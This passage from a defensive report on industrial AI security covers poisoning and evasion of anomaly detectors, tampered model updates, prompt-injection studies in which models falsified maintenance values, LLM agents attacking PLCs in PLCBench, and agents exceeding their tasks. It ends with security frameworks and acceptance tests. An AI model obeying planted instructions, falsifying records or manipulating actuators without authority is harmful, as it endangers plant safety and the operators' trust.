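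The taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute, adds a precise way to describe each attack. On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft that sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For the corrupted records, the analyst would record that the attack happens during training, requires write access to stored data, and works better if the intruder knows how the supplier selects records. Many frightening scenarios look less likely once the analyst has specified the attacker's knowledge. The draft concentrates on AI agents and is open for comment until 18 December. Until a final version appears, operators have the 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI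 section* reports that this edition has separate parts for predictive and generative AI. It therefore probably suits the station's two predictive models better.

### Poisoning

Data poisoning means corrupting training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. It could make the optimiser choose harmful setpoints. It could also make an anomaly detector miss attacks. An anomaly detector is a model that learns what normal operation looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so if its training records include attacks labelled as normal, it may accept similar attacks later.

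An early paper on data poisoning, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020), studied neural network detectors that keep learning while the plant runs. Retraining keeps a detector accurate as equipment ages, but it also gives an attacker who controls a sensor a chance to shift the range of behaviour the detector learns as normal.

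Many plants instead train their models offline from stored records. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested that arrangement in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, using data from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed built for security research. The data contain 449,919 records of 44 measurements, and about 12% of the records were taken during attacks. The researchers trained 11 detectors on normal records only, then repeated the training after adding attack records disguised as normal ones, equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training set. They scored each detector on untouched test data with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and is calculated as 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of alarms that are correct and R is the share of attack records that the detector catches.

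| Detector | F1 after clean training | Largest loss from contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network that reconstructs sequences (LSTM-AE) | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local density (LOF) | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Angles between neighbouring points (ABOD) | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours (KNN) | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| One-class support vector machine (SVM) | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Principal components (PCA) | 0.81 | 0.05 |
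| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.00 |

Adding randomly chosen attack records to the training data at a 1% share (about 2,800 records, or 46 minutes of data at one record a second) cut the scores of the top four detectors by half or more. The simpler methods lower in the table barely changed, apparently because they summarise the whole training set and depend less on individual records. The isolation forest lost nothing, but it missed 42% of attack records even after clean training. Ozbek and colleagues favour PCA and the support vector machine as compromises between robustness and detection. A supplier that shows only results from clean data would steer the operator towards the most fragile detectors in the table.

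The attacker in this experiment knew how the detector processed its data and could add records to the training set. An outsider wouldn't have that access at a real plant, but an intruder in the historian or in a vendor's training environment would. An engineer could also do the same damage by mistake, for example by exporting a month of "normal" data that contains an unnoticed incident. This makes the result more relevant to ordinary plants than most attack research. However, the result comes from a single testbed. The researchers also set each alarm threshold using clean, labelled examples of attacks, which few plants have, and they did not try to design the most damaging poisoned data possible.

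Poisoning can affect control as well as detection. In some newer methods, engineers compute a controller directly from recorded data without first building a physical model. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) describes how altered records can produce a controller that makes the physical system unstable. Skipping the physical model also removes a point at which someone might notice that the data are inconsistent.

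A statistical check on the records may miss tampering. One common check uses the Mahalanobis distance, d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)), where x is a set of readings, μ their usual average and Σ a matrix of how they normally vary together. A large d marks an odd combination, such as high fuel flow with falling steam pressure, even if each reading alone looks ordinary. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) shows how to alter data without changing this score. The attacker has to know the true mathematical model of the system and control the sensor channel while the engineers collect data. Hardly anyone outside the operator and its suppliers could meet both conditions. The result applies only loosely to the optimiser, which chooses targets and leaves the valve to the PLC, but an outer loop like this can also make the temperature swing if it overreacts.

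### Evasion

An evasion attack alters the inputs to a running model without changing the model itself. False vibration readings could cause the generator model to miss a failing bearing, and false readings of the boiler's condition could lead the optimiser to raise the steam temperature.

The best-known industrial experiments attacked anomaly detectors at waterworks. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) studies detectors that learn to reconstruct normal sensor readings. The detector compares each reading xᵢ with its reconstruction x̂ᵢ, averages the squared errors, (1/n) Σ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)², and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. An attacker who has already disturbed the process tries to change a few reported readings so that the average drops below the threshold.

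Changing 4 of 82 sensor readings in data from WADI, a water-distribution testbed, cut the detector's recall (the share of attacks it caught) from 0.68 to 0.12. Replaying old recordings of normal operation worked much worse, although people had assumed it was a very strong attack. Unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the readings, the replayed values clashed with the genuine ones and raised more alarms. One version of the new attack needed no knowledge of the detector's internals, only observations of normal traffic, and the researchers ran it in real time on a physical testbed. Zizzo and colleagues got a similar result on SWaT, where they hid attacks by altering an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors, according to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026).

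Both teams assumed an attacker who could rewrite sensor values on their way to the detector. At a well-segmented plant, that requires breaking through several layers or physically attaching a device to the network. Once inside, an intruder may meet little resistance, because much old equipment supports neither authentication nor encryption. In some tests, Erba and colleagues also let the attacker choose the most useful sensors, whereas a real intruder would be limited to those at the compromised substation.

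They note that authenticating every sensor signal would eventually stop the attack, though this would somewhat disrupt normal operation. Authentication would not stop the attack introduced in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, which leaves the values intact and changes only the timing of the messages.

Evasion is a reason for the station to keep at least one independent measurement, such as a technician's reading from a handheld vibration meter, which doesn't depend on the same network as the generator model.

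### Tampered updates and the vendor's cloud

An attacker who can replace the model does not need to fool it. They might break into the AI supplier's build system and alter the optimiser's model file, which the supplier would then deliver as a routine update. A careful attacker would make the altered model behave normally except under some rare condition, such as full load on a very hot day, so acceptance tests would probably miss the change. A digital signature proves that the file came from the supplier, but it does not reveal tampering that happened before the supplier signed it. The supplier may also have built on a third party's pre-trained model that was already compromised. SC Media reports that the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy treats data poisoning and model poisoning separately as supply-chain attacks, partly because developers rely heavily on third-party models.

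The generator model runs in the vendor's cloud, so an intruder there could change its predictions without touching anything at the station. Suppressing a true warning might lead to the loss of a generator, but sending false warnings could do wider harm. If the vendor monitors 300 generators, each supplying 400 megawatts, and an urgent warning leads owners to shut down one in ten at once, the grid loses 12,000 megawatts. The attack would require a convincing message and owners who act on it without checking, but no single plant could anticipate it from its own records.

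The cloud can also be a way into the plant if the historian's connection allows traffic in both directions. And the collected data are useful to an attacker even if he can send nothing back. CISA warns that putting operational data in one place helps attackers plan a more precise physical effect. (What they could extract from a trained model is a further concern.)

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a language model reads, so that the model acts on them. Neither of the station's systems reads text, but the planners might reasonably add an assistant that turns the generator model's warnings and the technicians' notes into work orders, which would make the attack possible.

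In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) gave five language models six kinds of industrial paperwork, including maintenance work orders, summaries of chemical hazards and quality reports. In 3,000 trials they planted an instruction either inside a source document or at the end of the user's request, and 65.1% of the attacks succeeded. For maintenance work orders, instructions to falsify a value worked 97% of the time, while instructions to leave something out worked only 27%. Models may follow instructions to falsify a value so often because a request to change a number looks much like an ordinary correction.

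The choice of model made the largest difference. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in 89.7% of trials and attacks on a Claude Sonnet model in 10.7%, though even Claude falsified values in 45% of the trials that asked for it. (Watson and colleagues give the Sonnet version as 4.6 in one place and 5 in another.) Three of the five models were small, older and freely downloadable, and they raised the average. An operator with a current commercial model should therefore expect a lower overall rate, but not necessarily a low rate of falsified values. All the documents were synthetic, and nobody checked whether the models did the job properly without an attack.

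This attack is worrying because it requires little access. To get text into a supplier's data sheet, an attacker only has to be a supplier or pass for one, and plants accept such documents every day. Instructions inside documents succeeded in 57.0% of trials. Instructions at the end of the request succeeded in 73.2%, but placing them there requires access to the software that assembles the request.

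Success rates were much lower in a public contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. To score, a participant had to make the agent both carry out a harmful action and conceal it, which is harder than making it change a number in a form, though participants had the advantage of seeing the agent's whole conversation. Even a low success rate gives little protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 200 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

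The attack also occurs outside laboratories. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses that confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages, or only about one page in 100,000. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, so an engineer checking the page by eye wouldn't see them. An assistant that looks up spare parts online could encounter one even if nobody was targeting the station.

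### AI agents as attackers

Language models can also carry out the attack. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent with network access to a PLC can cause lasting physical trouble. They connected four commercial PLCs to simulated processes, such as a water tank and a heater, and gave five language models a harmful goal. Each agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process and limited feedback on its state, but not the communication protocol, the control program or a map of which value controlled what. It had 100 actions to work these out.

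In 75 of 240 runs (31%), the agent produced the harmful condition and held it for the required time. GPT 5.5 did so in 38 of its 48 runs, and the other four models each did so in 5 to 15 of theirs. The agent succeeded at least once against every combination of PLC and process. Of the unsuccessful runs, 98 ended before the agent had read any valid data from the PLC. In another 62, it changed something that mattered to the process but could not hold the harmful state. Newer models have since overtaken all five, so these rates are more likely to understate the present danger than to overstate it.

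Unfamiliar equipment gave some protection. On two of the PLCs, only 12 of 60 runs got as far as reading data. When the researchers replaced the four makers' interfaces with a single common interface, all 60 runs reached a process-relevant change. Zhou and colleagues describe this protection as friction and advise against counting on it. In matched runs, giving the agents more detailed process data raised the share of relevant changes that led to lasting harm from 44% to 64%.

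The plant's protection logic also left gaps. In the heating task, the harmful range began at 130 °C, but the automatic trip acted only above 135 °C. In 20 of the 36 runs in which the agent made a relevant change, the temperature stayed in the harmful range for 30 seconds. The station has a similar gap, because its safety system trips at dangerous temperatures but tube damage begins at lower ones.

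Zhou and colleagues gave their agents a network route to PLCs deliberately left writable, which no competent operator would give an outsider. The experiment also had no control-room operators to step in and no real equipment to break. But the optimiser's server has a route to the control system, permission to write setpoints and a stream of live process data, because the optimiser needs all three to work. An attacker who takes over the server therefore starts with much of the access that the agents had in the experiment.

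### Failures without an attacker

Most bad outputs will probably have more ordinary causes. The most common is drift, the loss of accuracy as the plant moves away from the conditions the model was trained on. After a crew replaces a section of boiler tubing, heat passes into the steam differently, but the optimiser keeps choosing setpoints for the boiler as it was before. Nothing looks broken, so engineers need monitoring to notice the drift. Because these models are hard to interpret, they may not be able to tell at first whether the cause is drift or poisoning. CISA lists this difficulty among the reasons that recovery can take longer.

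Language models are prone to inventing answers. If an engineer asks an assistant for a bearing's temperature limit and the manual doesn't give one, the assistant may supply a plausible number. The danger grows as the assistant is allowed to do more. Liu and colleagues, whose agent wrote and installed its own control program, warn that such errors may lead directly to control failures or physical accidents.

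False alarms do harm when there are many of them. Suppose a detector checks 200 measurements every minute, or 288,000 a day. If one check in 100,000 raises a false alarm, the control room gets about three a day and can look into each. But if a crew changes the boiler's fuel and the rate rises to one in 1,000, the control room gets 288 a day, or one every five minutes. CISA points out that such errors distract operators and lead to further human mistakes. An attacker might also trigger many false alarms on purpose to hide something else.

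An AI agent may also exceed its task without anyone prompting it to. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes practices for handling such cases that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. Under their definition, a control incident must involve a significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. One of their examples is an agent that manipulates physical actuators without authority. An action that follows a prompt injection doesn't count, because an attacker gave the instruction. Either kind of action could do the same damage to the boiler, but the operator's response differs. After an injection, the operator looks for the planted text and for other systems that may have read it, whereas if nobody instructed the action, the operator has to ask whether the agent should have had that access at all.

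### Ranking, safeguards and owners

Sorting paths by consequence, then by reachability within each group, is better than multiplying scores. Some teams rate consequence and likelihood from 1 to 5 and rank by the product, but this puts a remote chance of killing someone (5 × 1) level with a frequent nuisance (1 × 5), which is hard to defend.

In the table below, a high consequence means possible injury or the loss of a major machine, and a medium one means a forced outage or damage that shortens equipment life. Reachability is high if the path can occur without an attacker or an attacker needs no special access, medium if it requires a supplier's account or systems, and low if it requires a position on the plant network. The ratings assume the safeguards in the fifth column are missing.

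| System and path | Attack or failure | Consequence | Reachability | Safeguard | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser: supplier's remote access to server to setpoint | Stolen account | High | Medium | Remote access stays closed outside approved sessions | Operator's security team |
| Optimiser: supplier's update to model to setpoint | Tampered model | High | Medium | Setpoint limits in the control system | Operator's control engineers |
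| Generator model: vendor's cloud to prediction to planners | Intruder suppresses warnings | High | Medium | Alarm limits and inspections continue | Operator's maintenance planners |
| Generator model: vendor's cloud to historian to control network | Intruder uses a return path | High | Medium | Connection carries outbound traffic only | Operator's network team |
| Generator model: sensor readings to prediction | Evasion | High | Low | Regular checks with a handheld meter | Operator's maintenance staff |
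| Optimiser: stored records to retraining to setpoint | Mislabelled or poisoned data | Medium | High | Comparison of new and old versions on trusted records | AI supplier |
| Optimiser: altered boiler to outdated setpoint | Drift | Medium | High | Return to the fixed setpoint when results worsen | Operator's process engineers |
| Generator model: prediction to planners | Flood of false warnings | Medium | High | Agreed error rate above which the vendor suspends warnings | OT vendor's AI team |

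The setpoint limits deserve the most attention because an optimiser can damage the boiler only by writing a setpoint, whether it is poisoned, tampered with or outdated. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a working example on an industrial air-handling plant run by a commercial PLC. A language-model agent there can change setpoints only through a single write path. Fixed code checks whether the agent may change that value, whether the new value is in range and whether a person has recently made a change. It also limits the size of each step and the total change per hour, and enforces a wait between changes. If a command passes, the code writes the value and reads it back. It records every command, including those it refuses.

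The station could copy this with a permitted range of 525 to 545 °C and a maximum step of 2 °C. The checks should run in the control system, since an intruder who controls the optimiser's server could switch off any checks that run on it. The range alone would still allow 545 °C all year, so the engineers should also cap the monthly average.

Each row has a single owner, even where several companies do the work, because a task with several owners often doesn't get done. The owner is responsible for showing that the safeguard works. For its row, the AI supplier does this by sending the operator the results of each comparison.

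CISA tells operators to update their threat models regularly to include new kinds of AI attack. A fixed date is easy to remember, but a new model version, a new connection or a major repair to the boiler should prompt an update before then. If the planners buy their maintenance assistant, somebody should add a row for prompt injection to the threat model before the assistant reads its first supplier document.

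## Choosing a secure development framework

The station's threat model assigns an owner to every safeguard, but it doesn't show the operator how carefully the AI supplier builds its model. A secure development framework is a published list of tasks for making a product harder to attack or less likely to fail. Some frameworks also allow an outside assessor to check that a company carries out the tasks. The frameworks relevant to industrial AI come from industrial security, AI security and functional safety. Different bodies wrote them for different purposes, and none covers the whole optimiser.

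### Industrial security

Makers of control equipment mostly work with the ISA/IEC 62443 family of standards. ISAGCA divides it into two lifecycles, one for a product and one for the "automation solution", the working system that an integrator assembles and an operator runs.

Part 4-1 of the family, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2018), covers the product. It applies to those who develop or maintain the product and explicitly excludes integrators and users. Its requirements are for processes rather than results and are grouped into eight practices.

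| Practice | Main tasks for the product's maker | What it could mean for the optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Security management | Assign responsibilities; protect the development environment and signing keys; set requirements for bought-in components | The supplier protects its training computers and vets any pre-trained base model |
| 2. Specification of security requirements | Describe the product's intended surroundings; model the threats | The threat model includes poisoned records and false sensor readings |
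| 3. Secure by design | Build several layers of defence; review the design | The model only proposes a setpoint, and separate code checks it |
| 4. Secure implementation | Follow coding standards; review the code | Reviewers also read the code that prepares training data |
| 5. Verification and validation testing | Test the product against its security requirements | Testers feed the model missing, frozen and absurd readings |
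| 6. Management of security-related issues | Receive, assess, fix and disclose reported problems | A report of harmful advice gets the same treatment as a software flaw |
| 7. Security update management | Qualify, document and deliver updates | A retrained model goes through the same steps |
| 8. Security guidelines | Tell customers how to harden, operate and dispose of the product | The manual gives the tested range and explains how to switch the AI off |

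The last column is an interpretation. IEC wrote the requirements for hardware, software and firmware in general, so an assessor might pass a supplier that left out several of these AI tasks.

Lembree and Staggs note in an article on using Part 4-1 alongside NIST's software guidance that outside certification is available. A certificate is evidence that a company has a sound process, graded by maturity level, but not that the optimiser picks sensible temperatures. An OT vendor might also hold a certificate for the division that makes controllers while a separate AI team trains models outside its scope, so the operator should ask whether the scope includes the training environment.

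Part 4-1 may soon change in Europe. A draft amendment, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026), is meant to align the standard with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. It would add a practice on security risk management, a requirement that products be secure by default, and four grades of security testing. National committees had until 5 June 2026 to respond, and publication is officially scheduled for August 2027. The draft adds or rewrites more than 30 definitions, none of which concerns AI.

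Part 4-1 continues to apply to the maker after delivery, because it covers fixes, updates and the end of the product's life. Other parts of the family cover the companies that install and run the product. Part 2-4 is for service providers such as integrators and maintenance contractors, with requirements on matters like remote access, accounts and backups. At the station it would apply to the integrator that installed the optimiser's server. Part 2-1 is for operators. ISAGCA's *Building a Resilient World* describes the core of what operators should do as a cybersecurity management system, through which they analyse, treat and monitor risks according to how much risk they are willing to accept. (The current edition, from 2024, calls this a security programme.)

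The NIST guide by Stouffer and colleagues covers much of the same ground as Part 2-1, but it is free and nobody certifies against it. In January, NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposed new or expanded guidance on AI and machine learning for the next revision, along with other topics such as digital twins and 5G. NIST released the draft fourth revision in September, with a summary of the main changes that includes more sectors, cloud connections, asset management, zero trust and a new structure based on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, but not AI. The draft may still discuss AI in places, but an operator shouldn't count on the final version to explain how to secure a model with write-back.

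### AI security

In November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA published guidelines for secure AI development, which now matter mainly as the basis for later documents. CISA adapted its four lifecycle stages for operational technology from these guidelines. It widened the second stage from development to "procurement or development", which suits operators that buy their AI.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) also builds on the guidelines. It is voluntary and groups 13 principles into five phases, adding a secure end-of-life phase to the guidelines' four. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and for most principles it names the parties mainly responsible. These include developers, who create or adapt a model, system operators, who embed or deploy it, and data custodians, who control the data.

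A company at the station can have more than one of these roles, and two companies can share the same role. The AI supplier is a developer. The station's operator is a system operator, and also a data custodian because it controls the historian. But the code's definition of a system operator includes businesses that deploy AI for others under contract, so the integrator is one too. Both companies therefore have the duty to test the optimiser before deployment, and each may assume that the other is doing it. If the station's engineers start tuning the model themselves, the operator also becomes a developer. The code probably doesn't cover a company that only resells a model without developing or deploying it.

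The UK government intended the code as the basis for a global standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). CISA lists the resulting technical specification, TS 104 223, and a guide to applying it among the top AI technical standards. ETSI has since issued the specification as a European standard, EN 304 223, which a supplier may find easier to cite abroad than a British code.

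NIST's SP 800-218A, finalized in July 2024, adds AI tasks to the Secure Software Development Framework, NIST's general list of good practices for software makers. NIST wrote it for generative AI and large general-purpose models, so it would suit the station's two predictive models less well than the maintenance assistant the planners are thinking of buying. According to Lembree and Staggs, teams working to Part 4-1 already follow the general framework's practices. If so, they would only need to learn the AI additions. Lembree works for Schneider Electric, which makes control equipment, so he has some interest in that conclusion.

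NIST's other project in this area is only a preliminary draft. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies the Cybersecurity Framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The draft proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for each of the framework's subcategories (Mondaq, *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*). That could be useful to a waterworks that can't do everything at once. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to use them in a first public draft before issuing a final version.

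Megas and colleagues also mention a series of AI "overlays" in preparation. An overlay selects and adapts controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. The OT guide already has an overlay for industrial systems, so an operator may eventually be able to apply both kinds to the same catalogue.

### Functional safety

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety systems that rely on electronics or software. Engineers start from a hazard, such as a burst steam pipe, decide how reliably a safety function has to prevent it, and then design, test and document the function to meet that requirement. The evidence, often a certificate, covers that function at a stated safety integrity level. The station's safety system would have such evidence, but the optimiser wouldn't, because it isn't a safety function. A trained model would also have trouble qualifying as one. CISA warns that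 AI systems may not meet the safety standards required in OT.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, covers using AI inside a safety function, using a conventional safety function to guard equipment that AI controls, and using AI to help design a safety function. The station uses the second arrangement, which is the easiest to defend because nobody has to prove anything about the inside of the model. TR 5469 describes risks and methods but sets no requirements, so a supplier can't strictly claim to comply with it.

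A successor with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is being developed. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project entry for Part 1, lists the same three uses and specifies that engineers should apply the document together with existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, adds that the document will cover, in general terms, how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. This would be useful because safety and security specialists often work from separate standards. The series isn't ready to use, though. Voting on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed only on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

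The frameworks differ most in the evidence an operator can get from them.

| Framework | Who does the work | What the operator can ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443-4-1 | Maker of the product | A certificate, with its scope and maturity level |
| IEC 62443-2-4 | Integrator or maintenance contractor | A certificate or assessment of its services |
| IEC 62443-2-1; NIST OT guide | Operator | Its own security programme and audit findings |
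| UK code; ETSI baseline | Developers, system operators, data custodians | A written answer to each provision, with test results |
| SP 800-218A | Developer of a generative model | A written account of its practices |
| Cyber AI Profile (draft) | Any organisation | A self-assessment |
| IEC 61508 | Maker and designer of the safety system | A certificate or assessment of the safety function |
| TR 5469 | Engineers combining AI with safety functions | A reasoned safety argument, but no certificate |

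### Accepting a retrained model

Suppose a crew replaces a section of boiler tubing, and the AI supplier retrains the optimiser on records collected since the repair. The supplier sends the station version 2 with a note that the new model saves 0.3% more fuel, and someone has to accept or refuse the update.

Under IEC 62443-4-1, the supplier should have protected its development environment, guarded the integrity of the model file and qualified the update before release. But the practice for qualifying updates covers only security updates, and a model retrained to save fuel may not be one, so a supplier could in good faith release version 2 without following it. The draft amendment comes closer to defining a pass, because it would attach an aim, a method and acceptance criteria to each module of security testing. However, version 2 could pass every security test and still run the boiler too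 hot. Under Parts 2-4 and 2-1, the integrator and operator should control the installation and keep a backup. If everyone follows these steps, the operator knows that the file is genuine and that the right people handled it, but may not know whether the model will overheat the boiler.

The UK code is more specific about models. Developers, data custodians and system operators must repeat their checks on data when they revise a model in response to feedback or continuous learning. Developers and system operators must rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use. Developers must also publish cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints of a file) so that the station can confirm it received the right version. The code recommends, but doesn't require, that developers treat a major update as a new model, with new security tests, and that they help system operators evaluate changes, for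 example through preview access. It doesn't define "major", so a supplier that retrains every month has an obvious reason to call each new version minor. It also doesn't set a score that a new version has to reach.

The functional safety group focuses on the hazard. The optimiser isn't part of the safety system, so the engineers ask whether version 2 changes anything that the safety case assumed. Neither security group would lead them to ask this useful question. For example, a model that runs the steam closer to the trip point may trigger the safety system more often than its designers planned for. But the engineers might not object to a version that stays well below the trip point and slowly wears out the tubes.

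CISA comes closest to providing the missing criterion. It tells operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control if the outputs fall below performance and safety limits, but it gives no values.

The operator can base its acceptance test on the damage it wants to avoid. Suppose its engineers estimate that every extra 10 °C doubles the rate at which the tubes wear. Wear relative to a steady 540 °C is then the average of 2^((T − 540)/10) over time, where T is the steam temperature. The engineers run version 2 on records that the supplier didn't use for training and calculate this average from the setpoints it chooses. They accept the model only if the result is at most 1.05, or 5% faster wear, and every setpoint lies between 525 and 545 °C. A version that spent half its time at 545 °C and half at 535 °C would stay in range and average exactly 540 °C, but it would fail because its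 relative wear would be 1.06. The cap on the monthly average that the station adopted in its threat model would have allowed it.

That limit depends on the metal in one boiler and the price of new tubes, so no standards committee could have written it. But a standard can make somebody choose a limit before seeing the supplier's results, when there is less temptation to fit the limit to the model. IEC 61508 already requires engineers to set pass and fail criteria in advance for the software in a safety function. The standard doesn't apply to the optimiser, but the operator can still set the optimiser's criteria in advance.

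### Whether IEC 62443 already covers embedded AI

Scott Reynolds claims in Food Engineering that a plant following ISA/IEC 62443 has little to fear from embedded AI, provided the plant can block unapproved connections. CISA complains that current international AI standards are "broadly aligned" to AI in IT environments. These statements don't strictly conflict, since Reynolds is discussing an industrial standard and CISA is discussing AI standards. If both are right, a plant can rely on its industrial standard and needn't worry much about the weakness of AI standards.

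An operator can block an AI feature in a new device from contacting the device's maker, but the feature may then stop working, possibly along with something the plant depends on. The operator can check for this by testing the device with the connection blocked before buying it.

Zone and conduit rules would close one of the eight paths to harm in the station's threat model, the return path from the vendor's cloud to the control network. They would make two others harder: the stolen remote-access account and false sensor readings. If the AI supplier also follows Part 4-1, tampering with the model file becomes harder too. That leaves four paths: an intruder at the vendor's cloud who suppresses warnings, mislabelled or poisoned training records, drift, and a flood of false warnings. The last three can happen without an attacker, over connections that the operator has approved. The count would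 differ at another plant, but similar paths would probably remain.

The draft amendment to Part 4-1 helps explain why. It defines essential functions and describes their failure as loss of protection, control or view. The optimiser can pick a damaging setpoint without causing any of these losses, because the safety system still works, the PLC holds the target exactly and the control-room operators can see and change everything. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the same concern came up at a NIST workshop on AI incidents: a technically secure system can still do harm through incorrect outputs.

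Reynolds could reply that the 62443 series covers more than zones. Part 4-1 requires a threat model and people with security expertise, and a competent team would include poisoning in that model even if the standard doesn't mention it. This is a fair point and the main reason to keep using the series. But it relies on the team's competence, and a standard exists partly to help customers who can't judge that competence themselves.

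ISA's position is less confident than its former president's. ISA's November 2025 position paper, *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation*, calls the technology immature, with "no well-established assurance regime and a lack of clear standards", and lists data poisoning and prompt injection among "genuinely new forms of attack". In announcing the paper, ISA (2025) stressed the key role of ISA/IEC 62443 in making AI systems secure and reliable. The organisation evidently thinks that the series is necessary but not enough, which seems right.

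The AI standards don't fill the gap either, and the UK code is an example of the problem CISA complains about. Under the code, system operators should monitor a model for changes "that could affect security", but this provision doesn't mention physical safety. They also have to deliver security updates to users, and the code doesn't cover plants that can't stop until their next outage. CISA recommends the ETSI documents in the same passage as its complaint and tells operators to work out how far AI standards apply to their plants.

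### NIST's planned profile for critical infrastructure

NIST intends to bridge this gap with a profile of its AI Risk Management Framework (its general guidance on trustworthy AI) for every critical infrastructure sector, which Sheh and Stanley propose in a concept note of April 2026. The profile would reconcile the vocabularies of AI and industrial engineering, adapt risk management to old and widely scattered equipment, and address the need for deterministic behaviour and fail-safe operation. Sheh and Stanley also ask the public which existing guidance needs reinterpreting before it can apply meaningfully to critical infrastructure, and in doing so they come close to conceding that CISA's complaint is justified.

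The note includes an invitation to join a community of interest and comment on drafts, but it gives no dates for them, so an operator can't plan a purchase around the profile. Even the finished profile is unlikely to include a limit on tube wear, because it has to serve hospitals and railways as well as power stations. Its most useful result might be a standard set of questions, so that a supplier with 500 customers doesn't have to answer 500 different questionnaires.

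### Combining the frameworks

A vendor that sells AI to plants should build on IEC 62443-4-1 and add the AI tasks to its eight practices. A separate process for AI would have its own threat model and release decisions, and would likely diverge from the process for the rest of the product. Most of the UK code's provisions clearly fit within the eight practices. Records of where training data came from and hashes of model files belong under security management, repeated evaluations under testing, preview versions under update management, and known failure modes under the guidelines for customers. If the product includes a language model, the vendor can also add the tasks in SP 800-218A.

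The vendor should commit in writing to treating every retrained model as an update that needs qualification, whatever the reason for retraining. It should also declare in writing whether the product performs any safety function. If it does, IEC 61508 applies from the first design meeting, and TR 5469 helps with what the older standard doesn't cover.

The station's AI supplier makes no control equipment and may never have worked to Part 4-1. Requiring a certificate could rule out the best optimiser on the market, or delay it by a year or more. The operator could first accept written evidence on security management, testing and updates, because those practices protect against a tampered or badly retrained model. It could then agree a date for evidence on the remaining practices. For the generator model, which runs on rented computers, the UK code is a better source of questions because it covers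 access through programming interfaces and contracts with cloud hosts.

An operator should have one security programme, based on Part 2-1 or the NIST guide, that covers its AI systems like any other equipment. It can then add the duties that the UK code gives to system operators: testing before deployment, rerunning evaluations, keeping a version it can restore and watching for gradual changes in behaviour. Before the operator allows write-back, its safety engineers should reopen the hazard analysis for the equipment that the AI will influence, and they should do so again if a new model version behaves differently near a limit.

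The frameworks will sometimes conflict. The UK code favours delivering a security update, while the station's engineers want several weeks to test it. With the optimiser, the operator can switch the model off and go back to its table of setpoints until the tests are finished, losing only the fuel saving. An operator without a working fallback has to either keep running with a known security flaw or install an untested change.

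A small waterworks can do a reduced version of this at little cost. The IEC standards cost money, but the NIST guide and the UK code are free, as is asking a supplier for its Part 4-1 certificate and reading the scope.

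## Preparing, training and testing the model

The acceptance test for a new version of the optimiser assumes that the records behind the model are correct and that somebody has already tried it under realistic conditions. Checking the records and trying the model both usually take longer than the training, which may run overnight. The AI supplier does most of the work, but it needs the station's records and engineers who can explain them.

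### From plant records to a signed model

The supplier first records where each piece of training data came from. For the optimiser, it notes the sensor, the period, the unit, who exported the readings and every later change. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with US, Australian, New Zealand and British partners, recommends keeping this history in a cryptographically signed ledger that allows additions but no edits. Whoever revises a dataset signs the revision, and each lasting change, such as resizing or cropping an image, becomes a new entry. At a plant, the usual changes are averaging, converting units and filling gaps.

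If someone discovers a year later that a temperature sensor read 6 °C low throughout March, the supplier can use the ledger to find which model versions were trained on that month's data and retrain them. NSA also recommends a hash for each dataset. Changing even one reading in ten million changes the hash, so tampering can be detected. But the faulty sensor's data would still have a valid hash, so someone has to check the sensors as well.

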